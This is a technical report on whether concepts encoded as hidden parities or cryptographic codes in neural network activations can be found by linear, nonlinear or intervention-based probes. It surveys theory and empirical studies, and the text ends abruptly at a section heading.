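Elimination on random subsets requires a lot of computation but is feasible on a computing cluster, and a few thousand labelled examples are enough. A gradient-trained probe has no realistic chance of solving the same problem. Still, *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) notes that all known methods for noisy k-way parities take time n^(ck) for some constant c below 1, so the exponent still grows in proportion to k.

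### From activations to bits

All these methods start from known features with exact values, but activations are real numbers that may mix thousands of features. If the features are independent and there are no more of them than activations, independent component analysis can in principle recover their directions from unlabelled activations. It also relies on averages, but it uses them to find directions whose distributions are far from Gaussian, as the distribution of a two-valued feature is. A researcher could then round each feature to a bit and apply elimination. This combination fails if the features are strongly dependent or outnumber the activations.

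Rounding errors and exceptions to the encoding have the same effect as wrong labels. If a researcher misreads each of ten relevant features 1% of the time, the parity computed from them is wrong about 9% of the time. For the 10-way parity in the table, this raises the number of runs needed for elimination on random subsets from 3 × 10¹⁰ to about 10²⁰. These methods are therefore worth trying on features that a researcher can already read almost perfectly, especially if the suspected parity is small.

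### Lattice reduction for periodic encodings

Lattice reduction can find a wave along a hidden direction if the values are almost perfectly exact. Suppose the label is the number y = cos(2πγ·w·h), where w is an unknown unit vector and γ is a known frequency. Taking the inverse cosine of yᵢ and dividing by 2π gives a number zᵢ with

γ·w·hᵢ = ±zᵢ + Kᵢ,

where the sign and the whole number Kᵢ are unknown. If they were known, d examples would give d linear equations for the d entries of w.

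One more example makes it possible to find them. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so there are numbers λᵢ, computable from the activations, with Σ λᵢhᵢ = 0. Multiplying each equation by λᵢ and adding them up removes w:

Σ λᵢ(±zᵢ + Kᵢ) = 0.

This is a relation with whole-number coefficients between the known numbers λᵢzᵢ and λᵢ. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm finds such relations by searching for short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* proves that, for Gaussian inputs, d + 1 examples are enough to recover the direction in polynomial time.

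The method is important for the theory but nearly useless for probing. Its proof holds only for errors up to about exp(−d³), where d is the number of activations, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. For ten activations, that requires more than 400 decimal digits of precision, while 32-bit numbers have about seven. The running time grows roughly as d⁶, which is about 5 × 10²¹ for 4,096 activations before any other factors. A yes-or-no concept also gives only the sign of the wave, so the method can't take the inverse cosine.

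Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, used LLL to find a direction along which the data take only evenly spaced values, again from d + 1 examples. Such data lie on parallel sheets, like the thin sheets in which two classes share their low moments, but the method works only if the sheets have no thickness. As they explain, their result does not contradict the statistical query bounds for that problem, because the hard cases have sheets of noticeable thickness.

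### Changing the input one feature at a time

All the limits so far apply to randomly drawn examples. Parities become easy to identify if the researcher can choose the inputs. Changing feature i alone in any input changes the label if and only if feature i belongs to the hidden set. One original input and 4,096 changed copies, one for each feature, are therefore enough to identify a parity of any size.

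A small parity requires far fewer labels. Changing a group of features reverses the label when the group contains an odd number of relevant features, as about half of all random groups do. The researcher can repeatedly halve such a group, keeping the half with an odd number of relevant features, and isolate one relevant feature after 12 tests. Finding all four members of a 4-way parity takes about 60 tests.

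Occasional wrong labels do little harm because each test compares only two labels. If 10% of labels are wrong, a comparison is right 82% of the time, so repeating each test about 40 times and taking a majority vote will usually give the right answer for every feature. Gaussian elimination lacks this protection because it adds many labels together. The kernel bound above still holds for inputs chosen in advance, so training a kernel probe on carefully changed inputs helps little.

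The method requires changing one feature at a time, which is difficult in text because adding a negation, for example, also changes the sentence's length and often its grammar. If two relevant features always change together, the label never changes and both look irrelevant. Comparing the activations before and after each change helps catch such cases, provided the researcher can read the features. Someone must also label every new input, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for a concept such as whether the author is lying.

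### Editing the activations

A researcher can change the activations directly and run the rest of the network. If the output depends on the concept, as when the prompt asks whether a statement is true, the output replaces a label. Each test then requires one run of the later layers and no human effort. The relevant features are the ones that reverse the output when changed.

Derivatives can help even if the feature directions are unknown. Suppose the output depends on the activations only through k directions, so that f(h) = g(u₁·h, …, u_k·h). By the chain rule,

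∇f(h) = (∂g/∂z₁)·u₁ + … + (∂g/∂z_k)·u_k,

where zⱼ = uⱼ·h. The derivative at every input is thus a combination of the relevant directions. PCA on the derivatives from many inputs can find the space they span, after which a small probe has only k numbers to search. This differs from the gradient that trains a probe, which follows the label's average correlation with the probe's own units. In a real network the output depends on many other things, so the relevant directions may be hard to separate from the rest. The derivative can also be zero where the output has levelled off, even though a larger change would reverse it.

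Edits can mislead if they produce activations that the network never computes. Suppose the later layers compute an XOR as |x₁ + x₂| − 1, as in the two-unit network from the first section. With x₁ = 1, changing x₂ from 1 to −1 correctly changes the output from +1 to −1. Overshooting to −3 gives +1, the same output as before the edit. Copying the feature's value from another real input avoids this error, but the resulting combination of features may still be one that no real input produces.

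An edit may also have no effect because the network has a second copy of the feature, perhaps in the activations of another word, or because the later layers don't use the concept even though the activations contain it. A null result is therefore weak evidence, while a reversal across many inputs and with realistic values is much stronger.

### The network's later layers as a decoder

If later layers of the network compute the concept, there may be no need to search for a decoder. Suppose a linear probe fails at layer 10 and succeeds at layer 20. Layers 11 to 20 followed by the linear probe are then a decoder for the activations at layer 10. Training the probe only had to find a direction at layer 20, because the network's own training had already found the rest. Linear probes take little compute to train, so training one at every layer should be the first thing to try after a failure at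 one layer.

In a transformer, later layers combine information from many words. To test whether one word's activations at layer 10 carry the concept, a researcher can insert them into a run on an unrelated sentence and see whether the probe at layer 20 still gives the right answer. If it does, those activations carry the concept in a form that later layers can use. Otherwise, the information may have come from other words, or the unrelated sentence may have disrupted the computation.

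The approach fails if no later layer makes the concept linearly readable, which can happen if the network uses the features separately and never computes their parity. A compromise is to initialize an MLP probe with the weights of one of the network's later layers and then train it further. The symmetry argument for random initial weights does not apply to such a probe. The copied units may already combine the right features, but this is not guaranteed.

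### Labels for intermediate concepts

Extra labels can supply the lower steps that make staircase functions easy, even without a probe that learns several concepts at once. Suppose the concept is y = x₁x₂x₃x₄, and the researcher also has labels for p = x₁x₂. Since p² = 1, multiplying the two labels gives

y·p = x₃x₄.

One probe can learn p and another can learn y·p. Each target is a hidden XOR, which is far easier to find than the 4-way parity y. Multiplying the two probes' predictions then gives y.

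Any pair of the four features would work equally well as the intermediate concept, but a label for x₁x₅ does not help, because y·x₁x₅ = x₂x₃x₄x₅ is another 4-way parity. Multiplying the outputs of several probes also compounds their errors. If four probes are each right 95% of the time and err independently, their product is right 83% of the time, by the same formula as for sums of noisy labels.

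The main condition is that the researcher can guess a useful intermediate concept. If a dataset has labels for many concepts, the researcher can automate the guessing by multiplying the target label by each of the others in turn and training a linear probe on each product. With 1,000 labelled concepts, this takes 1,000 linear probes and finds any encoding that is the product of one labelled concept and one linearly readable feature. Some of these probes will do well by chance, so the researcher should confirm any success on fresh examples.

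## Does training by gradient descent stop networks from forming such encodings?

Training by gradient descent makes hard encodings less likely but does not rule them out. If a network and a probe both learn from the final label alone, both fail on a parity of many features. But a network usually trains on far more data than a probe, and its data may include intermediate steps that the probe's labels lack. The network can then learn computations that the probe cannot. The result is usually easy to read at some layer, but not necessarily the one a researcher probes.

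### The argument that gradient descent can read what it wrote

The argument has four premises:

- Gradient descent trained the network, so the limits on learning from averages apply to the network as well as to the probe.
- Gradient descent does not learn a computation that lowers the loss only once it is complete.
- A concept that affects the network's output becomes easy to read at some layer.
- The probe receives the activations of that layer, and a training signal as good as the network's.

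If all four hold, a probe can find every concept that the network uses.

The claim that activations are easy to read has some support. A language model's score for each possible next word is a weighted sum of its last-layer activations, so when a model answers "true" or "false", the difference between the two scores is a linear probe for the answer. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) gives further reasons to expect readable hidden layers. Many networks pass activations from layer to layer by addition, training on labels favors concepts that a linear function can separate, and linear codes can perform about as well as nonlinear ones. Marshall and Kirchner still regard the full explanation as an open question.

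The assumption that the probe's training signal is as good as the network's is much harder to defend. By the earlier estimates, ordinary training needs about 69 billion examples to find a 4-way parity among 4,096 features, far more than a probe with 100,000 labels has. Suppose a language model trains on ten trillion words, and one word in a hundred depends on the parity. It then gets 100 billion relevant examples and might learn the parity directly. A 5-way parity would take about 280 trillion examples, too many for either. The extra data therefore lets the network learn parities with only one or two more features than the probe can.

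The network's training data may also be easier to learn from than the probe's. Features in natural text are rarely balanced, but a researcher may balance them in the probe's dataset. The network also learns to predict thousands of different words, while the probe's label may have only two values.

### Unprocessed and computed concepts

A language model's first activations contain every property that follows from the text, however hard it is to extract, even if the model's weights are random. Every network that preserves its input therefore has hard encodings that training did not create.

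A concept is unprocessed at a layer if the activations contain only the features that determine it, and computed if the network has combined those features. For example, four features x₁ to x₄ in the activations determine the product x₁x₂x₃x₄, but the network may never compute it. Similarly, a model can translate a statement without computing whether the statement is true, even if it encodes all the relevant facts.

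Changing the features can help to tell the two cases apart. Reversing two features, such as x₁ and x₂, leaves the product of all four unchanged. If the later layers use only the product, reversing any two features leaves the output unchanged, and reversing any one has the same effect as reversing any other. If the later layers use the features separately, reversing some pairs will usually change the output.

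A network can also leave a concept unprocessed at layer 10 and finish computing it by layer 20. The concept's encoding at layer 10 is then the function that layers 11 to 20 carry out, which may be as hard to learn as the output of a deep random network. Although the network eventually computes the concept, the features at layer 10 might look the same if it never combined them. A failed probe at layer 10 is therefore no evidence that training formed a hard encoding there. The argument that training makes concepts readable is plausible only for concepts the network has already computed.

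### Learning a parity through intermediate steps

A network can learn a large parity if its training data include the parities of smaller groups of bits. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, studied the parity of an unknown half of the input bits. They arranged the relevant bits in a binary tree. Each node at the lowest level is the parity of two bits, each higher node is the parity of the two nodes below it, and the top node is the answer. For 32 input bits, 16 of them relevant, the tree has 14 intermediate results and one final answer.

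During training, the network is given the correct results of all the earlier steps and predicts the next one (teacher forcing). When tested, it has to use its own predictions. Wies and colleagues prove that the error rate of the final answer is still at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. They then prove that a simple recurrent network learns the task with polynomial size, data and training time. Each step depends on only two earlier values, so the network never has to learn a large parity in a single step.

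They tested the same idea on Transformers the size of BERT-base, with inputs of 8 to 256 bits. On the 32-bit task, the network learned easily with the intermediate labels but learned nothing without them in more than two million steps. The failure is striking because a computer could check all of the roughly 600 million ways to choose 16 bits out of 32.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, show why the steps are so easy to learn. Their one-layer transformer generates one intermediate result at a time by averaging earlier values with adjustable attention weights. A fixed function then turns the average of two bits into their product. The weights start equal, so every earlier value counts the same. The gradient for step m contains averages of the form

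E[x_m · x_a · x_b],

where x_m is the correct result of the step and x_a and x_b are two earlier values. If x_m is the product of x_a and x_b, this average is 1. For almost all other pairs it is zero apart from sampling error. With somewhat more than d² examples for d input bits, a single gradient update increases the right weights enough to solve the parity.

In Kim and Suzuki's experiments, the parity involved 32 of 64 bits. Each model trained on 100,000 examples, although fewer than a hundred are enough to determine the parity. When a model trained only on the final answer, its loss stayed at that of a constant guess. The model trained with teacher forcing solved the task. A third model had labels for the intermediate steps but computed each step from its own earlier predictions. It improved on some steps but never got the final answer right, because early mistakes caused errors in the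 later steps. It succeeded once Kim and Suzuki added a check that blocked later steps until the earlier ones gave useful results, and it then learned the tree one level at a time.

The theorem for training without intermediate steps is weaker evidence than these experiments. It rules out success in a polynomial number of queries when there are exponentially many examples, but with only polynomially many examples it rules out little at the precision Kim and Suzuki use for their positive result. To rule out success with 64 gradient queries on 64 bits, it would need about 10²⁷ examples, ignoring constants. It also assumes an adversarial error in each gradient.

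The positive result of Wies and colleagues extends beyond parities to any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Such a function has a circuit of polynomial size, and a recurrent network can learn it efficiently when the output of each gate serves as an intermediate label. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible for any efficient algorithm to learn from the final labels alone. A network trained on the intermediate labels could therefore compute a concept that no efficiently trained probe could learn from the input and the final label, even if the probe's training did not use gradients.

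Wies and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of intermediate labels could give the same advantage. For large parities, it could not if the labels are themselves parities. One extra label divides a 32-way parity into two steps, and at least one of them must add 16 or more new features. A count of the positive features in the hidden set is much more useful. It is linear in the input, so ordinary training finds it quickly, and the parity then depends on a single number with 33 possible values. A network that learned to count something for one task might therefore be able to learn the parity of that count for another.

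In these experiments, the network reads the intermediate results as part of its sequence, much as a language model does when it trains on worked solutions. The intermediate steps make the computation learnable, and they also make it easier to probe once the network has carried them out. A probe that reads the activations before the first step has to find the whole parity, but one that reads them after the last intermediate step has to compute at most an XOR of two results.

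### A concept that no layer makes easy to read

As a network multiplies features together, a concept that is a 4-way parity at layer 10 may become an XOR at layer 11 and linearly readable at layer 12. It may become harder to read again after the network has used it, because later layers can overwrite it. A probe therefore benefits from this computation only if it is trained on the right layer.

In some cases no layer is right. Suppose a network has learned the product of eight features in steps. It first forms the pairs x₁x₅, x₂x₆, x₃x₇ and x₄x₈, then multiplies the pairs two at a time, and finally multiplies the two results. The features themselves remain in the activations throughout. Let the concept be

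c = x₁x₂x₃x₄.

Reversing c while x₅ to x₈ stay fixed always reverses the output, so the concept affects the output. But every product the network forms contains both members of a pair or neither, whereas c contains exactly one member of each pair. A probe must therefore use at least one single feature from each of the four pairs to build c, so the concept remains a 4-way parity at every layer, including the last.

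The example is artificial, but it refutes the claim that any concept that affects the output must become easy to read somewhere in the network. Training makes the network's own steps easy to read, and a researcher's concept may not be one of those steps. This matters less for a concept the network has to report directly, such as whether a statement is true, than for one that affects the output only in combination with other things.

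### Constructed weights and cryptographic codes

Limits on learning do not apply to weights that someone writes directly. Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023), in *Intractability of Learning the Discrete Logarithm with Gradient-Based Methods*, point out that replacing each gate in a logic circuit with a few neurons produces a compact neural network. A network can therefore carry out any efficient program, whether or not gradient descent could have found it. Limits on learning also give no assurance when a network is optimised to hide information, because the training signal then favours encodings that are hard to read.

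Marshall and Kirchner argue that even an honest pursuit of efficiency could make activations impossible to decode. Their example is the discrete exponential. The network receives a prime p, a number g and an exponent x, and has to output the remainder of gˣ after division by p. They choose g so that its powers run through every number from 1 to p − 1. For p = 11 and g = 2, the powers are

2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, 1.

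Repeated squaring makes it easy to calculate a power, even for huge numbers. Finding the exponent from the power is the discrete logarithm problem. For the prime 11, we can look it up in the list, where 9 is the sixth entry, so x = 6. For well-chosen primes with hundreds of digits, no efficient method is known for ordinary computers, and widely used cryptography relies on this difficulty.

Suppose the network uses an optimal code, so its last layer keeps only the information needed for the answer. That layer then contains gˣ and nothing else about x. For fixed p and g, gˣ determines x, so the layer still contains enough information to identify x. But any efficient decoder that recovered x from the activations would also solve the discrete logarithm problem.

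Unlike a hidden parity, this encoding is hard to compute as well as hard to find. If the discrete logarithm is hard, no probe of feasible size can compute the encoding, so the probe fails because of its limited form rather than its training.

Some properties of x remain easy to decode. Raising gˣ to the power (p − 1)/2 gives 1 if x is even and −1 if x is odd. In the example above, 9⁵ leaves the remainder 1 because 6 is even. Marshall and Kirchner therefore mention a stronger version in which the network encrypts the message with a public-key scheme that protects every bit of it.

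The argument depends heavily on the network using the optimal code. Real networks retain much more than they need, and a network that adds each layer's output to its input may carry x to the end. In their own measurements on an image network, Marshall and Kirchner found a code that was neither highly redundant nor as compact as possible. Training with dropout, which randomly switches off units, made the codes more redundant. A researcher could also read x at the first layer, where it is part of the input.

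A later layer that received only gˣ could not use x, because it would have to solve the same discrete logarithm problem. If later layers use a concept, they must contain a workable decoder for it. The argument therefore shows that information about past inputs can become unreadable, which is less worrying than an unreadable concept that still guides the network's behaviour.

### Would training find the discrete exponential?

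Marshall and Kirchner call the function "very likely learnable" for large numbers, but they report no experiment and note that their proof requires only that the network exist. Existing experiments give little reason to expect training on final answers to succeed for numbers large enough to make the logarithm hard to compute.

Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, trained a four-layer transformer to compute the remainder of aᵇ after division by c, with a and b up to a million and c at most 100. Accuracy was 13% when they drew a and b uniformly, and reached 80% when they made small numbers more common. This shows that gradient descent can learn modular exponentiation on a small scale, but with c at most 100 anyone can invert the function with a short table. The result doesn't show whether gradient descent can learn the function when c is a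 prime with hundreds of digits.

Exponentiation consists of repeated modular multiplication, and even a single multiplication by an unknown number is hard to learn. In *Machine learning for modular multiplication*, Lauter, Li and colleagues (2024) gave gradient descent the exact formula, b = a·s modulo p with small errors, so that it only had to find the secret number s. The loss has a deep minimum at the correct s and is almost flat elsewhere, so they replaced the gradient with its reciprocal to get more useful step sizes. For primes between 251 and 222,553, their method found 12 to 16 of 20 secrets within p steps. For the largest prime, the successful runs took between 2,952 and 172,156 steps, which is not consistently better than trying every possible secret. They also trained transformers on error-free pairs of a and b, which often memorised the answers when p and s were small but generalised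 poorly otherwise.

Takhanov and colleagues prove a limit for the reverse direction. They consider groups with a prime number p of elements, in which the base of the logarithm is an unknown a, and ask a model to predict whether the logarithm is even or odd. The variance of the gradient across different bases is at most

C · G² · ln(p)/√p,

where G² bounds the average squared length of the model's own gradient and C is a constant. For a 128-bit prime this is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ times C·G². In their experiment, a dense network with 1,000 units per hidden layer succeeded less and less often as they made p longer.

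The theorem does not apply to Marshall and Kirchner's example, where the group has p − 1 elements. Because p − 1 is even, whether the logarithm is even or odd does not depend on which valid base is used, so the family of targets contains only one function. The theorem does cover addition modulo p, where taking a logarithm means dividing by a. Division is easy to compute, so a compact network could do it, but gradient descent gets almost no signal about which network is right.

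This case supports the argument that gradient descent can learn to decode the encodings it produces. Dividing by an unknown a is the same as multiplying by another unknown number, so the theorem applies equally to a network that has to learn multiplication by a from examples, at least for the last binary digit of the result. Ordinary training would therefore not have taught the network to perform the multiplication that a probe could not learn to undo.

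Training on intermediate steps breaks this symmetry. By the theorem of Wies and colleagues, a recurrent network can learn the discrete exponential if its training data include the result of every gate in a circuit that computes it. A language model that writes out repeated squaring line by line may come close to this, but the exponent and all the intermediate results are then in the text and can be read without a probe. For the encoding to be hard, the network would have to learn from the steps and later carry out the same computation without keeping them. None of these experiments tests whether a network can do this.

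### Does every learned computation need an incremental path?

The difficulty of modular arithmetic fits a broader view that gradient descent assembles computations from parts. On this view, training must have more than an exponentially small chance of finding each part, and each part must reduce the loss when added to those already in place. Staircase functions can be built this way, unlike parities. If every learned computation is built this way, one could in principle understand a trained network as a series of small additions, each simple given the ones before.

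A network may learn a concept through intermediate steps that don't appear in the probe's labels. For example, a network that learned x₁x₂ for one task and x₃x₄ for another can easily learn the product of all four, while a probe trained only on labels for the full product has no such easy path. The view that networks learn incrementally therefore limits what the network's whole training could have produced, but it doesn't show that a probe can learn a given resulting concept from labels for that concept alone.

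The view is also hard to make precise outside simple cases. The proof for parities relies on different parities being uncorrelated on balanced features, and nobody has an equally convenient set of building blocks for the computations in a language model. It is also unclear how many of those computations resemble parities. Parities may be a rare pathological case, and much of human thinking seems to run in parallel. But some reasoning may be a long chain of steps that gives no useful result before the end. A network would need help from simpler tasks to learn to imitate such reasoning, and it might not learn the most efficient method.

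The path by which training reached a computation also doesn't show what remains in the activations afterwards. In Africa and colleagues' experiment, accuracy for the divisors 23, 46, 69 and 92 rose together from about 20% to 100% within 25 passes of 300,000 examples each, which suggests that the network had learned something the four divisors share. But in plots of the network's vectors for individual numbers, the multiples of 23 formed no clear group before or after the jump. The plots showed only two or three of 256 dimensions, so a probe trained on all of them might still have found one.

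## What encodings have been found in trained networks?

Most of the encodings found in trained networks are linear or nearly linear. A few require a probe that can multiply two features. None of the studies below found a parity of many features in a language model, but this is weaker evidence against such parities than it seems, because most of the studies used probes that would miss them.

### XORs of unrelated features

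A linear probe cannot read the XOR of two features from the features alone, but a network can compute the XOR and store it along a separate direction. In January 2024, Marks reported that a language model does this even for features with no obvious connection. *Compressed Computation* (2025) tried to explain this observation.

The experiment used about 3,000 statements that a city is, or is not, in a certain country. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Marks recorded the 5,120 activations at layer 14 of Llama-2-13B over the final full stop and trained linear probes on 80% of the statements. On the remaining 20%, the probes detected which prefix a statement had, whether it contained "not" and whether it was true. They also detected the XORs of these features almost perfectly, including the XOR of prefix and negation, which has no evident use for the model.

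With 2,400 training examples and 5,120 activations, a linear probe can fit almost any labels, so only its held-out accuracy is informative. The held-out statements were not fully independent of the training set, because a statement could be in one and its negation in the other. This doesn't explain the result for the XOR of prefix and negation, because a statement and its negation share a prefix and so have opposite XORs. A probe that had memorised a label for each city would therefore do worse than chance.

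As a control, Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter arrays. Probes could still detect the prefix and the negation, but their accuracy on the XOR was at most 75%. A linear classifier can reach 75% by predicting OR, so this result is not evidence of an XOR direction.

By this standard, the one replication attempt with reported numbers failed. It used a different model and 100,000 Amazon reviews with the same two prefixes. Probes read the prefix and the sentiment with more than 90% accuracy but reached at most 75% on their XOR. The researcher called the results preliminary. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, XOR probes passed 75% only at the last layer of one training checkpoint. The Llama result is convincing for the features Marks tested, but how far it extends to other models and less prominent features is unclear.

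### Where the XORs might come from

If a and b equal 0 or 1, then

a XOR b = a + b − 2ab.

A linear probe that can read a and b therefore needs only one more quantity to compute their XOR, which can be anything that depends on the product ab. Suppose one activation equals c·ab plus a linear function of a and b. The probe can recover the product by subtracting the linear part and dividing by c. If c is 0.1, noise in that activation is multiplied by 20 in the XOR score.

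A network could compute the XOR of two features by accident. For example, an attention head that writes both features into the activations may write one more weakly when the other is present, which would create an XOR direction as a side effect. A researcher tested a related idea by passing vectors of +1 and −1 through ten random ReLU layers with skip connections. XORs became linearly readable when each feature occurred in many copies, but not when it occurred once. Features in language models are often redundant, though perhaps not to that extent, and the shuffled Llama shows that random weights of the right size aren't enough to produce readable XORs.

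XORs may also be useful. Negation reverses the truth of a statement, so a model might routinely combine "not" with other features. Or early layers might compute many combinations before it is clear which ones later layers will need. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

*Compressed Computation* supports the accidental explanation with a small network trained to compute the AND of pairs of inputs. The neurons that compute ANDs also make XORs linearly readable, but reading an XOR takes larger weights. A probe can read a single input by giving the total outputs of the network's four classes of neuron weights of 4, −4, 8/3 and −8/3, while reading an XOR takes weights of 0, 20/3, 20/3 and −40/3. The XOR's weight vector is 2.4 times as long, so training a probe with a penalty on large weights will tend to favor the single input.

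The strength with which a network encodes the XOR of two features, a and b, affects ordinary probes. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a on data in which b never changes. The XOR is then the same label as a, up to sign, so the probe uses both directions. If both are equally strong, the probe drops to chance when b changes. If the XOR direction has only 40% of the amplitude of the a direction, the probe still works, with about 72% of its original margin. In Marks's data, the XOR varied less than the single features and appeared only from about the sixth principal component onwards. A truth probe trained on "Alice:" statements worked on "Bob:" statements, but one trained on statements without "not" transferred poorly to negated ones.

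### Are there XORs of three or more features?

Marks's data give weak evidence about three-way parities. Truth is the XOR of negation and whether the city and country match, so the XOR of prefix and truth is a three-way parity of prefix, negation and match. But truth is useful for the model to compute anyway, and once it has done so, it only needs the XOR of two features, prefix and truth. A parity of three unrelated features would be a much stronger test.

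Accidental XORs probably become fainter as they combine more features. If the product of two features appears at a tenth of the features' own strength, a product of three might appear at a hundredth. By a theorem of Forster, making every parity of n features linearly separable takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions, so 5,120 activations can do it for at most 24 features. This limit does not rule out encoding the parity of every pair, or a selection of larger parities useful to the network.

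In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) tested a three-way parity on Pythia models. They first trained linear probes for simple true-or-false features, then fitted polynomials to the probes' scores. The lowest polynomial degree that worked matched the known degree of each of five Boolean tasks, across several layers and two model sizes. This shows that a probe can build a three-way parity once someone has found the three features, but not whether the network had computed the parity or whether a probe could find it among thousands of features.

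### Codes that are hard to see but easy to read

Some encodings look complicated when one inspects individual neurons but pose no problem for a linear probe. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on known logical formulas, mostly with one hidden layer, and worked out the codes from the signs of the weights. In their simplest example, the network has to compute x₃ AND x₆. Both inputs send positive weights to the same set of neurons, say numbers 4 and 10, and each of these neurons computes

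ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1),

which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Other pairs of inputs use other sets, which may overlap. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated pairs, but the sum over one set still gives the right answer if the overlaps are small.

A linear probe can compute that sum, so this encoding is easy in this report's sense. As Adler and colleagues made the formulas longer, the networks could no longer fit codes with small overlaps, and their accuracy broke down. They did not appear to switch to any other kind of code. This is mild evidence that networks don't use hard encodings to save space, although these networks were tiny and the formulas consisted of ANDs and ORs.

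Linear probes can also read encodings built from products. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* studies a network trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes can read the state of every square. The paper replaces the separate probes with one vector per square, one vector per colour and a matrix that binds them together, and the original probes can be recovered from these parts. The encoding is a product of square and colour, but each probe reads one fixed square, so the product reduces to a linear function of the colour.

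*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) makes a similar case for recurrent networks and for subjects, verbs and objects in language models. In both papers, nonlinear structure explains how linear probes relate to each other, and finding the concepts did not require a nonlinear probe.

### Circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found features that need at least two dimensions. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild each activation from a few elements of a large dictionary. A two-dimensional feature tends to be spread across many similar elements, so they grouped the elements by cosine similarity and plotted the activations that each group rebuilt.

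GPT-2 represents the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around separate circles. Mistral 7B has circles for days and months. Engels and colleagues also intervened on these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found that the models use them for calculations such as adding a number of days to a weekday. These interventions are much better evidence than a probe alone, because they connect the encoding to the model's behaviour.

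The circles are nonlinear only in a weak sense. As Engels and colleagues point out, each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and two linear outputs are enough to read a position on it. Some concepts defined on a circle are harder to read, such as whether a month is odd or even, which changes twelve times around the circle. A polynomial of degree n can change sign at most 2n times around a circle, so a polynomial probe restricted to the two coordinates needs degree six.

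Lee and Kondor confirmed this rule on artificial data for every degree from two to eight. Polynomials one degree too low performed at chance, while those of the right degree were 98.5% to 99.5% accurate on new points. Lee and Kondor call the task "circular N-parity", but it differs from a hidden parity because the probe already has the relevant plane. Since there are only twelve months, a researcher could also read each month separately and look up whether its number is odd.

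### Codes based on magnitude

Recurrent networks provide a more strongly nonlinear example. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read a sequence and repeat it. Small networks stored the token at each position at a different scale instead of along a different direction. To recover the sequence, one reads the token at the largest scale, subtracts it, and then reads the next.

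Similarly, storing the digits 7, 3 and 1 as 0.731 keeps all three but puts them in a single direction. The first digit is easy to estimate from the number. The third digit switches between odd and even every time the number rises by 0.001, so its parity is a rapidly alternating wave, of the kind that is hard for gradient-trained probes to learn. The recurrent networks had many dimensions and short sequences, so their codes were far less extreme than this example.

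*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* trained linear probes to read each of six numbers from a recurrent network's final state. The probes were nearly perfect for simple recurrent networks but less accurate at some positions for GRUs and LSTMs, which have gates that control what the network keeps. Either a magnitude-based code or simple forgetting would produce this pattern.

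The magnitude codes are the clearest case in this section of trained networks forming an encoding that a standard linear probe cannot fully read. The researchers could find them because they knew exactly what the network had to store, and because its ability to repeat the sequence proved that it had stored it.

### How much nonlinear probes gain

Several papers train linear and nonlinear probes on the same activations. *MedProb* (2026) predicts the answers to questions about medical images. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) predicts whether a language model answers medical questions correctly. *Refit the Probe* (2026) covers tasks in which a network must track a changing state, such as which brackets are open. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tests whether the caption encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, retains colours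 and spatial relations.

| Study | What the probes read | Nonlinear probe | Linear result → nonlinear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MedProb* | Medical answers, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | MLP | 81.3% → 80.9% |
| *MedProb* | Medical answers, Qwen3-VL-8B | MLP | 81.4% → 81.6% |
| *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* | Correctness of medical answers | Kernel | AUROC 0.720 → 0.734 |
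| *Refit the Probe* | Tracked state, most readable layer | MLP | Gain of at most 0.75 points |
| *Refit the Probe* | Open brackets, first layer of a Mamba network | MLP | Gain of 6.05 points |
| *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* | Colours, last layer of CLIP | MLP | Score 0.292 → 0.319 |
| *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* | Spatial relations, last layer of CLIP | MLP | Score 0.066 → 0.086 |

The gains are tiny except in one early layer. In *MedProb*, the MLP did much worse than the linear probe on macro-F1, which gives rare and common answers equal weight. The score fell from 85.9% to 81.1% for Llama and from 82.3% to 71.3% for Qwen. Comparisons on other concepts also show little benefit from MLPs. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether a model's own activations predict its mistakes better than another model's do, and MLP and linear probes led to the same conclusion in all nine factual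 tests. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found linear probes more selective than MLPs for word identity and grammatical endings.

If networks make concepts easier to read as they process them, an MLP probe should outperform a linear probe by more in early layers. *Refit the Probe* interprets its early gap this way. In CLIP, the MLP's score for spatial relations peaked at 0.214 in an early layer, and its advantage over the linear probe had disappeared by layer 10.

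These comparisons are good evidence that the concepts contain few simple nonlinear parts that a linear probe misses, but poor evidence about hard encodings. If the remaining errors depended on a 4-way parity, a linear probe and an MLP would both miss it and reach the same score. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* goes too far in taking the kernel's small gain as confirmation that linear probes capture nearly all the available signal, because a kernel probe can explain only a small fraction of a typical hidden XOR.

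Spiridonov and colleagues reconstructed the inputs of layers in nine image networks, using a linear decoder and then adding MLPs of increasing width. At layers that compress their input, the reconstructions kept improving as the decoders got wider, so the researchers treat their results as lower bounds on what each layer retains.

### When multiplying features helps

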